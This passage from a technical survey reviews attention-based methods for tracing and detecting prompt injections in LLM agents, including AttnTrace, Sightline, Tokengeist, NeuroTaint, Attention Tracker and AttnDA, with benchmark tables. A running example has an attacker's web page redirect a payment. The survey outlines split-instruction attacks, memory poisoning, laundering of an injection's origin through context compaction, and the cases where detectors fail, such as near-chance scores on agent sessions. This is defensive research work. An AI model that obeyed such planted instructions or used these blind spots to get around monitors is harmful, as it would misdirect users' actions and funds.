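| False documents | AttnTrace | 0.40 | 0.99 | 9.2 |
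| False documents | TracLLM | 0.37 | 0.91 | 150.3 |

With two malicious segments among the five returned, precision can't exceed 0.40, or slightly more where an instruction spans two segments. Both methods came close to that maximum.

The high recall is a little surprising, because AttnTrace's subsets separate the two texts more often than not. Apparently each text still draws enough attention on its own, probably because both repeat the question and mention the magazine, which sets them apart from ordinary documents.

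Wang, Geng and colleagues also split an instruction into four pieces. One tells the model to look for two strings, two contain the strings, and the last tells the model to join them and carry out the result. They scattered the pieces across long documents and traced the outputs of GPT-4o-mini. When AttnTrace returned five segments, its recall was 0.77 to 0.87 on the three datasets. When it returned ten, recall rose to 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell to about 0.45. Current models mostly resist this attack, so the researchers had to remove the user's instruction. This probably made tracing easier, because no legitimate task was competing for the model's attention.

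### Segments that duplicate each other

Copies are the opposite case, because each one is enough alone. Proposition 3.10 in the paper by Xu and colleagues generalizes the removal test's problem with copies. If the output depends only on whether at least one copy remains, deleting any single copy has no effect. Only deleting every copy can change the output, so an auditor has to know or guess where all of them are. An auditor who deleted each source in turn and dropped every one that scored zero would conclude that the payment had no source.

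To test this, Xu and colleagues added an unrelated segment and up to two extra copies of a segment's value to a prompt. They kept only cases where the output contained the value both with and without the extra copies, which left 216 to 289 groups of prompts for each of four models. Each method had to score the original segment above the unrelated one. The table shows the range across models with two extra copies.

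| Method | AUROC with two extra copies |
|---|---|
| Sightline | 0.990–1.000 |
| AT2 | 0.882–0.996 |
| RTBAS | 0.842–0.987 |
| Replacement | 0.883–0.918 |
| AttnTrace | 0.706–0.959 |
| ContextCite | 0.649–0.904 |
| Removal test | 0.540–0.688 |

The removal test scored between 0.929 and 0.966 without extra copies, so two copies brought it close to guessing. Sightline's near-perfect result shows that an attention-based method can still find a segment that has copies. AttnTrace did much worse than Sightline on three of the four models. It also scored lower than Sightline on ordinary prompts, so the copies may account for only part of the gap.

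The task was easy in one respect, because the alternative segment was unrelated to the output. A harder test would include a similar segment that the model read but didn't use, such as a record for another supplier called Alice. Sightline's result also doesn't show which copy of a repeated value the model relied on. If the account number appears in both the trusted record and an untrusted email, a tracer that reports both correctly identifies the segments that reached the output, but the operator still can't tell whether the agent would have paid correctly without the email. The operator could find out by deleting the email and running the agent again.

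### Contexts of 100,000 tokens or more

Nobody appears to have tested the accuracy of attention-based attribution in contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The longest documents in AttnTrace's main tests averaged 18,409 words, or roughly 25,000 tokens. Researchers have measured attention itself in much longer contexts, but for other purposes.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the identifying code of the one that answers a question. On web search questions, it identified the right document 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents, but only 0.2% of the time with about a million. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in one of the model's 28 layers fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The size of the output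 barely changed, with other documents making up the difference.

At every size tested, single heads still gave the right document the highest query-key score more often than the model named it, though this signal also weakened. A tracer that ranks segments within each head might therefore hold up better in long sessions than one that averages attention weights, but this is only a guess from a retrieval experiment.

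Multiplying the query-key scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, and letting some layers attend to fewer documents, raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%. The multiplication is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' result that a token's lead in score must grow with the logarithm of the context's length.

These figures don't isolate the effect of length. The collection included many documents chosen because they looked relevant but weren't, and longer contexts contained more of them. Training also used collections of only 256 documents, while the largest test used 10,000. The documents couldn't attend to one another, whereas in an agent's session each new tool result can attend to everything before it.

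Measurements of sinks cover shorter contexts for the newest designs. According to Rizwan and colleagues, measurements for gated models end at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has a one-million-token window, but its developers published only benchmark scores and no sink measurements. Kimi K3 also replaces ordinary attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a mechanism that keeps a running summary of fixed size, so an attention-based tracer could read attention weights in only the other 24.

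## Can influence reach the output indirectly, through other layers or earlier turns?

A segment can influence an output that never attends to it. Within one forward pass, another token can take in the segment's content and pass it on. Over a session, the model's own reasoning, notes and summaries can also carry that content forward, sometimes long after the original text has left the context. In tests so far, indirect influence within a forward pass has had little effect on a tracer's accuracy. Influence through the model's own writing matters much more, because a tracer that examines only the last call traces the output to text the model wrote, but not to the source of that text.

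### A token in the middle

For example, a transformer might have two layers of one head each and a context of three tokens: a digit of Mallory's account number on the web page, the line break after the page, and the position where the agent writes the payment. In the first layer, the line break puts 0.8 of its attention on the digit and 0.2 on itself, while the output position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the output position puts 0.9 of its attention on the line break, 0.1 on itself, and almost none on the digit.

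Let each token's vector be a single number, 10 for the digit and 0 for the other two, and let the heads copy values unchanged. The first layer adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the line break, and the second adds 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to the output position. If the digit were 20, the output would be 14.4, so the output depends on the web page. But the page's reading mass at the output position is zero in both layers. A tracer that relied on reading mass would attribute the output to the line break, which had no content of its own.

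Theorem 3.2 in the paper by Xu and colleagues accounts for such routes. It extends their result for a single head, where a small change passes through only in proportion to the attention weight, to a whole transformer. Let $B_\ell(t)$ be an upper bound on how strongly a small change in segment $S$ can affect position $t$ after $\ell$ layers. Before the first layer, it is 1 for the tokens of $S$ and 0 for all others. Each layer then updates it:

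$$B_{\ell+1}(t) = \lambda\,B_\ell(t) + \sum_{i<t} B_\ell(i) \sum_h g_h\,a^h_{ti}$$

The first term covers what position $t$ already holds, and the second covers what its heads $h$ bring in from earlier positions. The constants $\lambda$ and $g_h$, which are specific to each layer and position, limit how much the layer can amplify a change. With all of them set to 1, the bound in the example is 0.8 for the line break after the first layer and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the output position after the second. This matches the 7.2 that the output position received from a digit of 10.

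The bound expands to a sum over every route from the segment to the output. Each route contributes the product of its attention weights, times the constants. If there is no route, a small change in the segment can't affect the output. Adding up the routes one by one is impractical. A two-step route in Qwen3-8B uses two of the 36 layers, one of the 32 heads in each, and one intermediate position. With 1,000 possible positions, there are about 645 million two-step routes.

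Sightline therefore measures only the direct route, in which an output position attends to the segment itself. On Qwen3-8B, the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a segment, and adding features for two-step routes did not improve Macro-F1. The added features likely did not help because a segment whose content travels through other tokens usually also receives enough direct attention to reveal its influence.

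This is reassuring for calls like the ones Xu and colleagues tested, but the median was 71%, so in half the cases at least 29% of the effect took another route. Their prompts averaged fewer than two segments, so there were few other segments for content to pass through. They also turned reasoning off, so the answer couldn't draw on analysis the model had written first.

### Following attention back through the layers

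Other researchers have tried to add up the indirect routes. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that need only the attention weights. Both average the heads in each layer and then mix the resulting weights $W$ equally with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own content up to the next layer.

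Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves along a connection, multiplies the proportions along each route and adds up the results. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, so a single route can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows. It then computes the largest flow that the whole network could carry from the output position down to a given token.

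For the three-token example, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Digit on the web page | Line break | Output position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention averaged over both layers | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Attention rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Both methods find the digit but still rank the line break above it, partly because the assumption of an equal mix credits the line break with content of its own, which it doesn't have. Neither method accounts for what a head does with the text it attends to, so a head that passes on nothing counts as much as any other.

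Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn and compared the change in the prediction with the token's score. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model they used to classify sentiment, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so the improvement almost disappeared. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that these tests compared the two methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark that was independent of the model.

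The results also come from encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder, the type of transformer behind current chat models, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so in rollout any share that reaches it stays there. If every later position gave 10% of its attention to the first token, rollout over 36 layers would assign that token 84% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but that wouldn't remove the effect of an attention sink. The computation needed for attention flow also grows with the fourth power of the context length, so doubling the context multiplies the work by 16.

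Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, take account of what each head adds. Their method starts from the vector at the top of the residual stream and works down. At each step it splits a vector $y$ into the contributions $z_j$ that sum to it, including one for every pair of a head and an earlier token, and measures how close each one is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

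where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A contribution's importance is its share of the total proximity. The method drops contributions below a threshold and repeats the process for those that remain.

This can handle heads that cancel each other. In the earlier example, the web page added 6 through one head and −6 through another, while the supplier record added 2, for a total of 2. The proximities are 0, 0 and 2, so the record correctly gets all the credit. But if the page had added 3 and −3, it would have wrongly received a third of the credit despite having no effect on the total.

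Ferrando and Voita also treat the attention weights as fixed. Their method can therefore show what a head copied but not why the head attended there, so it might give no credit to a word on the web page that attracts attention to the wrong account number. In long contexts, the threshold could also make the method miss influence spread across many tokens. The threshold was 0.03 or 0.04 in their GPT-2 tests, so if 50 similar tokens each supplied 2% of a vector, the method would drop them all.

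On two simple tasks, one of which was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the routes in GPT-2 mostly passed through the heads that earlier researchers had found by swapping activations between prompts. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated version of that search. Ferrando and Voita also applied it to OPT-125m and Llama 2-7B, but they studied the roles of model components and did not test whether the routes identify the document responsible for an output in a long context.

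### Layers that work without attention

In hybrid models, text can also influence the output through routes that attention weights don't capture. State-space layers, such as the Mamba2 layers in Nemotron, keep a running summary of the text so far. At each token, the layer shrinks the summary by a factor that depends on that token, then adds the token's contribution. A token can therefore affect the output by adding to the summary or by erasing what earlier tokens contributed.

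Suppose the supplier record has contributed 5 to the summary, and a token on the web page then shrinks the summary by a factor of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Only 0.25 of the record's contribution is left. The page has nearly erased Alice's account number, even if it added nothing of its own. Proposition 3.13 in the paper by Xu and colleagues gives the general formula. If the token at position $s^*$ did not shrink the summary, the layer's output at position $t$ would change by

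$$\left(e^{F}-1\right)\sum_{s<s^*} K_{ts}\,x_s$$

where $e^{-F}$ is the factor by which the token shrinks the summary, $x_s$ is the input at position $s$, and $K_{ts}$ is the weight with which it still counts at position $t$. In the example, $F$ is 3 and the sum is 0.25, so the change is about 4.75. The formula doesn't depend on how much of the token's own content the layer later uses.

In ordinary attention, by contrast, a small change in a token can reduce the attention other tokens receive only in proportion to the token's own attention weight, which a tracer can measure.

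Sightline uses only Nemotron's 4 attention layers, not its 21 Mamba2 layers, and it was less accurate on Nemotron than on the three pure transformers. Erasure may explain part of this gap, but so may the smaller amount of attention data (480 numbers per segment for Nemotron, against 3,456 for Qwen3-8B). Using a pure transformer as a stand-in worked slightly better, but text that Nemotron erased leaves little trace in the output for a stand-in to detect.

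### Through the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer may then draw more on the reasoning than on the original documents. Suppose an agent writes one sentence of reasoning before it makes a payment. A tracer attributes 70% of that sentence to a web page and 30% to a supplier record. It attributes 80% of the payment to the reasoning sentence and 10% directly to each document. The page and the record have equal direct scores, but adding their influence through the reasoning gives the page 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 and the record 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

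Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, generalise this calculation in a method called CAGE. They use any attribution method, attention-based or not, to score how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it. They set negative scores to zero, scale each sentence's scores to sum to one, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The total influence over all routes is

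$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers routes with one sentence in between, and so on. The series ends because sentences depend only on earlier ones. This is the same sum over routes as in rollout, but between sentences instead of layers.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on multi-step reasoning questions, using four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved the results by up to 40% on average, and by 134% in the best case, compared with summing the direct scores.

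CAGE's assumptions limit what its scores can mean for security. Because every sentence's scores sum to one, CAGE always traces the whole output back to the prompt, even if the model took a fact from its training. And because it has no negative scores, it can't represent a sentence that counts against a source. If the agent writes that it will ignore the web page's instruction and then pays Alice, CAGE may credit the page for the correct payment. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph.

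Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors* that a few sentences in a model's reasoning, typically ones that state a plan or backtrack from earlier reasoning, have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. If the web page influences one such sentence early on, it could affect the payment even if the later reasoning never mentions the page.

### Tracing back through earlier turns

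Over several turns, the source can disappear from the context. Suppose the agent opens Mallory's web page in turn 3 and saves a note to its memory with a new account number for Alice. Ten turns later, the user asks it to pay Alice, and the agent retrieves the note and pays Mallory. Even a perfect tracer for that last call would trace the number to the note, which the agent wrote, and not to the web page where it originated.

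A tracer can make this mistake even when the whole conversation is still in the context. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this provenance collapse. In one of its examples, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. A tracer applied to that sentence gives its highest score to the preceding tool result, which confirms that the booking was cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier turn, where the agent used the customer's health reason and an insurance field in the booking record to work out that the customer was eligible.

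Tokengeist applies an ordinary tracer repeatedly. It scores all earlier turns and selects the top three. If a selected turn came from the model, Tokengeist traces that turn in the same way. If it came from the user or the developer, the search stops there. The model didn't write the tool results, so there is no attention to trace from them, and Tokengeist jumps from a tool result to the call that requested it and continues from there. By default, it goes back at most eight steps. At the end, it removes links that score below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

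Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations between agents and users. A tracer found 11 to 38% of the original sources when applied once, depending on the model, and 82 to 94% when applied repeatedly. The improvement held for all five tracers they tried, including AT2, AttnTrace and plain averaging of attention. It also held when an open model traced conversations by GPT-4.1, whose attention weights were not available.

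These are large gains, though language models wrote the reference answers. Three authors reviewed 100 of them, and people settled the 1.1% of cases where the models disagreed most. The conversations were ordinary customer service and office tasks, so the results don't show how well the method traces text from an attacker.

Two of Tokengeist's design choices could cause problems in a security investigation. First, it doesn't treat a tool result as a final source. It would trace Mallory's page back to the agent's decision to open it, and then to the user's request, so the page would appear only as an intermediate step. Second, it traces an earlier turn as a whole, not just the part that influenced the output. If the agent's note summarised five web pages, all five could appear as sources of a payment that used one line of the note.

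### Carrying labels forward

Tracing backwards requires complete records of the current session and any earlier session in which the agent saved the note. The alternative is to label text when it arrives and carry the label forward. The system labels the web page "untrusted". When the agent writes the note, the system has to determine whether the page influenced it and, if so, attach the label to the note. The memory store has to save the label with the note and return both when the note is retrieved. The payment call then carries the label too, even though the page is no longer in the context.

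Without a tracer, a cautious system would have to label everything the model writes after it has read the page as untrusted. This leads to label creep, where the label spreads to outputs that never used the untrusted text. An attention-based tracer could be used at each step to decide whether the output needs the label. Xu and colleagues designed Sightline to analyse one call at a time, so other software has to combine the results over a session. But if a tracer misses the page's influence on the note, every later step that relies on the note also loses the label, so errors can accumulate.

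Current memory systems often keep a claim but lose the limits that its source placed on its use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Source labels can be wrong or missing even when few attacks succeed. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack success rate of only 8.3% in one test with a small Qwen model, but memories in that test lost their source while keeping its apparent authority 99% of the time. Filtering the memories by source afterwards failed because the summary no longer recorded the source correctly.

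Every intermediary also has to preserve the original source's label. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) considers an attacker who gets false data into a tool that the agent trusts. The attack succeeds 100% of the time if the tool's output inherits the tool's trusted label, but never if the output keeps the label of the original source. However, keeping the original label also discounts true corrections from untrusted sources. When an untrusted source was right and older information was wrong, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average.

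The label must come from the channel the text arrived through, not from the text itself, or an attacker could write that a page is trustworthy. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adopts this rule and notes that untrusted text can lose its label when the agent summarizes it. *PerMIT* (2026) stores each summary of untrusted text as a new untrusted item. It creates a trusted copy only if the user sees the text and confirms it, and it leaves the original unchanged.

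### NeuroTaint: tracking influence from the logs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's logs after the fact. It combines saved labels with a comparison of texts and doesn't use attention. NeuroTaint builds a graph of everything the agent fetched, stored and retrieved, saves the labels with each memory, and reloads them in the next session. For each sensitive call, such as a payment, the graph shows every untrusted text that could have reached it.

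NeuroTaint then looks for signs that a text did reach the call, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. It adds a random code to each untrusted text when the agent fetches it, and checks whether the code appears in the call.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares meanings, using vectors that a small language model computes for each text.
4. It splits long documents into chunks and compares each chunk, so that one planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

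If none of these finds anything, the text may still have influenced which action the agent chose. For example, if a web page says that all results must go to a certain address before any other step, the agent may send its own research there without copying a word from the page. For such cases, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's history with the page replaced by a neutral placeholder and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. This resembles the removal test, but the result is another model's prediction rather than a measured change in the agent's output.

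Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of them with influence from an untrusted source. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels along tool calls, had an F1 of 0.522. The table shows how many scenarios of each kind the two systems reported. In the last three rows, every report is a false alarm.

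| Scenario | Total | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording copied into the call | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Content rewritten over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Source changed the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Content reused in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence, source and sensitive call both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No influence, same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
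| No influence, fact known from training | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The result for later sessions is the clearest evidence that saved labels help, because FIDES lost its labels when the first session ended. NeuroTaint handled delay better than rewriting. It missed seven of the 42 cases with repeated paraphrasing because each new version moved further from the original wording and meaning.

NeuroTaint's errors on the 14 scenarios with a shared topic are more troubling. It flagged all of them, apparently because it can't distinguish text derived from a source from text that is only similar to it. If the agent reads an article about payment fraud and then writes an unrelated memo on payment fraud, NeuroTaint may report a connection. Attention might help here, since it records what the model did with the article, but no attention-based tracer was tested on these scenarios.

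The comparison with FIDES is somewhat unfair. FIDES reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it didn't work with them. But leaving those four out raises its F1 only to about 0.58, so most of the gap remains.

The benchmark also labels each scenario by its intended outcome, even when a run turns out differently. This made little difference with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, at least partly because the stronger model often refused to pass on the planted content. Those runs had no influence to find but still counted as misses, so the lower recall is weak evidence of how well NeuroTaint would trace real influence in a stronger model.

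### When the context becomes a summary

When an agent in a long session approaches its context limit, the software around it usually has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the old context and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the tools that do it. A session can be compacted many times. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out can no longer reach the model later in the session.

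Compaction replaces dozens of segments with one summary written by the model. The user's request, the supplier record and Mallory's page are all merged, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that the summary loses the origin of its parts. A tracer can then find that the payment came from the summary, but not which part of the old context was responsible. Labelling the whole summary as untrusted would be safe, but every later action would then carry the label.

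A summary can also drop the user's constraints while keeping the text they were meant to guard against. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints in one set of tests, whereas extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. A constraint's position also affects whether it survives. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) placed constraints at different points in a context of 100,000 tokens, and one summariser kept 36% of those near the top, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those near the end. With half as much text, it kept 59%, 70% and 81%. Users often set constraints at the start of a session, where this summariser was most likely to lose them.

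The summary may even introduce an instruction that nobody gave. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a case in which compaction turned the assistant's own plan into an unauthorised action on another task. Such a case need not involve any outside text, so a search for untrusted sources could find nothing.

A tracer could recover some of the lost origins by treating the summary as an output. The operator would keep the old context in a log, trace each sentence of the summary back to it, and label each sentence separately. If only one sentence came from Mallory's page, a payment that relied on the others would not get that page's label. This would require accurate tracing in contexts near the model's limit, where attention-based methods have hardly any test results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates an agent's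 record along the whole chain from the original source through tools and memory to the final action.

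## Do attention signals reveal injected instructions in agent sessions?

Attention signals reveal most injected instructions in short prompts, but a well-known detector that relies on them did little better than guessing on agent sessions. A classifier that weighs all of the model's attention heads did much better, though only after training on sessions from the same benchmark. Unlike the tracers described so far, a detector often has to classify the context before the model has written any output.

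### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examines where a model attends from the last token of its prompt, the position at which it predicts the first word of its answer. In Llama-3-8B, certain heads attend heavily to the user's instruction when the accompanying data is harmless. When the data contains an injection, these heads shift attention from the instruction to the injected text. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect and found it stronger for attack styles that succeeded more often.

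Their detector, Attention Tracker, averages the attention that a chosen set of heads $H$ gives to the instruction $I$:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} m^{h}(I)$$

Here $m^h(I)$ is head $h$'s reading mass from the last prompt token to the instruction. The result is the focus score, and the detector reports an injection if the score falls below a threshold.

To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and paired each with an instruction to say a random word. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. A head qualifies if its attention to the instruction satisfies

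$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attacked}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attacked}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation over the sentences. Suppose one head gives the instruction 0.60 on clean sentences and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. It qualifies, because 0.48 is greater than 0.36. A head whose attention falls from 0.50 to 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.05, doesn't qualify, because 0.30 is less than 0.50.

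Suppose two heads qualify and the agent is about to pay Alice. With only the supplier record in the data, the heads give the user's request 0.58 and 0.46, for a focus score of 0.52. With Mallory's web page added, they give the request 0.22 and 0.14, for a score of 0.18. A threshold of 0.35 would flag only the context that includes the web page.

In Llama-3-8B, the rule keeps about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). Using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a public collection of short prompts with and without injections, while averaging over all heads gave 0.821. Tightening the rule from four standard deviations to five lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

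Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and 0.99 to 1.00 on a set of text tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier that Meta trained to recognise injections, scored 0.75 and 0.97 respectively. Attention Tracker's results are excellent for a method that needs no real attacks to set up and no extra run of the model. But the deepset prompts have no user instruction, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" in front of each. This dummy instruction is a poor substitute for a request that requires the model to use the data.

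Hung and colleagues also lengthened the data and found that the focus score fell only slightly. They concluded that length has little effect.

### From short prompts to agent sessions

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on the banking and Slack tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, using the same five models as Hung and colleagues. For each session, they computed the focus score at the step where the agent processes the tool result that may contain an injection, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data.

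Kawasaki and Lee's score follows the public code for Attention Tracker, which differs from the formula in the original paper. The code divides a head's attention to the instruction by its total attention to the instruction and the data. If a head's attention is 0.10 on the request, 0.30 on the tool result and 0.60 on an attention sink outside both, its score is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 0.25. They also fixed an error in the code that shifted the boundaries between segments by one token.

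With heads chosen on synthetic sentences, the method still worked on short prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97 on deepset, but the average on AgentDojo was 0.57. Four of the five models scored between 0.39 and 0.59 there, and only Gemma 2, at 0.83, did clearly better than guessing.

In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo sessions largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this failure to the length and structure of tool results. Even a harmless result can draw attention away from the request if it is long, because all the tokens share a head's attention. If a head splits its attention 0.80 to 0.20 between the request and a 100-token tool result, the split would become about 0.12 to 0.88 with 3,000 similar tokens and unchanged query-key scores. That gives a lower focus score than in the attacked example above.

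But length alone can't explain an AUROC near 0.5. If every session's score fell by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change, and lowering the threshold would restore the detector's performance. The scores must also vary among harmless sessions by as much as an injection would shift them. That is plausible in agent work, because a model often has to attend closely to the tool result to finish the task, such as when it looks up Alice's account number.

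### A classifier that uses every head

Kawasaki and Lee replaced the average over a few heads with a linear discriminant, a weighted sum that separates two groups. Their version, AttnDA, gives each head $h$ the weight

$$w_h \approx \frac{\mu_{\text{attacked}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{v_{\text{attacked}} + v_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the means $\mu$ and variances $v$ are those of the head's focus score in the training data. The full formula adds a small correction that keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero. A session's score is the sum of $w_h$ times the head's focus score, and a high total indicates an attack.

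For example, suppose one head's focus score typically falls from 0.60 to 0.50 under attack, with a variance of 0.01 in both clean and attacked sessions. Its weight is −0.1/0.02, or −5. Suppose another head's score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, with a variance of 0.0025 in both groups. Its weight is 0.1/0.005, or 20. A typical clean session then scores −5 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.20 = 1.0, and a typical attacked one scores 3.5. Attention Tracker would use neither head, because its rule requires a larger fall than the first head shows, and the second head's score rises.

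The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. InjecAgent is another set of attacks on agents that use tools, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks that contestants wrote against an email assistant.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, trained on same dataset | AttnDA, trained on same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
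| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo suggests that the attention weights do contain a signal, which Attention Tracker can't use even when it chooses its heads on AgentDojo. But AttnDA has to train on AgentDojo to learn that signal. It scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when it trained on the synthetic sentences or any of the other datasets.

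A classifier that uses the model's hidden states instead of its attention also transferred poorly to AgentDojo. It scored 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained there, but only 0.54 to 0.59 when trained on other datasets. Across all pairs of different training and test datasets, it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. So attention carries over to new data better than hidden states do, but not to AgentDojo.

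AttnDA also depends on ignoring correlations between attention heads. Kawasaki and Lee trained a version of the discriminant on AgentDojo that included all of these correlations in Qwen2-1.5B. Its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92 on AgentDojo but fell from 0.84 to 0.41 on InjecAgent, probably because the extra parameters fitted peculiarities of a small training set.

### Heads that move the other way

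To see why training doesn't carry over, Kawasaki and Lee compared the weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2-1.5B on different datasets. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for sets of weights in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. AgentDojo's weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from any other dataset. Weights from two random resamples of AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80, so chance differences between samples don't explain the gap. The heads that respond to injections in short prompts seem to be largely different from those that respond in agent sessions.

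Many heads also changed direction on AgentDojo, where 41.7% had positive weights, meaning that the user's task got a larger share of their attention when an injection was present. Heads with positive weights held 27.1% of the total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. Attention Tracker's rule discards all of these heads.

Nobody has shown why these heads reverse. A conflict between the user's task and the tool result might shift some heads' attention back to the task, but some other difference between the harmless and attacked tool results could produce the same figures. Qwen2-1.5B may also be unusual, since Attention Tracker did worse on it than on any other model in the AgentDojo test with synthetic training. About a quarter of the model's heads had no stable sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the AgentDojo training data, so the exact share of reversed heads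 is uncertain.

The study's main weakness is its size. GPU memory limited the AgentDojo subset to 51 samples (25 from banking and 26 from Slack), which Kawasaki and Lee had to split between training and testing. AttnDA's AUROC was 0.94, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 that accounts for uncertainty from the small test set but not from the small training set. The training and test samples also came from the same two environments, so AttnDA may have learned how these particular banking and Slack records look with an injection in them.

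The other agent datasets have problems too. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless samples. For LLMail-Inject, Kawasaki and Lee made the harmless emails by having GPT-4o-mini delete the injections from the attacks. This leaves the harmless emails shorter than the attacks, so part of the detectors' success could come from this difference in length.

Other researchers also use learned classifiers. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains one on attention from every layer and head, and argues that Attention Tracker's threshold is hard to carry over to different inputs. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to judge each token of the outside text separately. Its system, Rennervate, learns which heads and which response tokens to rely on, then averages each token's score with its neighbours' scores. It reports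 an injection if enough consecutive tokens look suspicious, and it can delete those tokens so the agent can continue with the rest.

In its paper's tests, Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences on five models and transferred successfully to five datasets and two attacks that were not in its training data. It trains on 100,000 injections across 300 language tasks, far more than Kawasaki and Lee had. That may still not be enough for long agent sessions, given how poorly the other classifiers transferred to AgentDojo.

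### Shortening the context before detection

If harmless text hides the signal, removing most of it should help. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue contexts of more than 10,000 words, using a method they call attribution before detection. They used AttnTrace to find the three segments that contributed most to the model's answer, then ran Attention Tracker on only those three.

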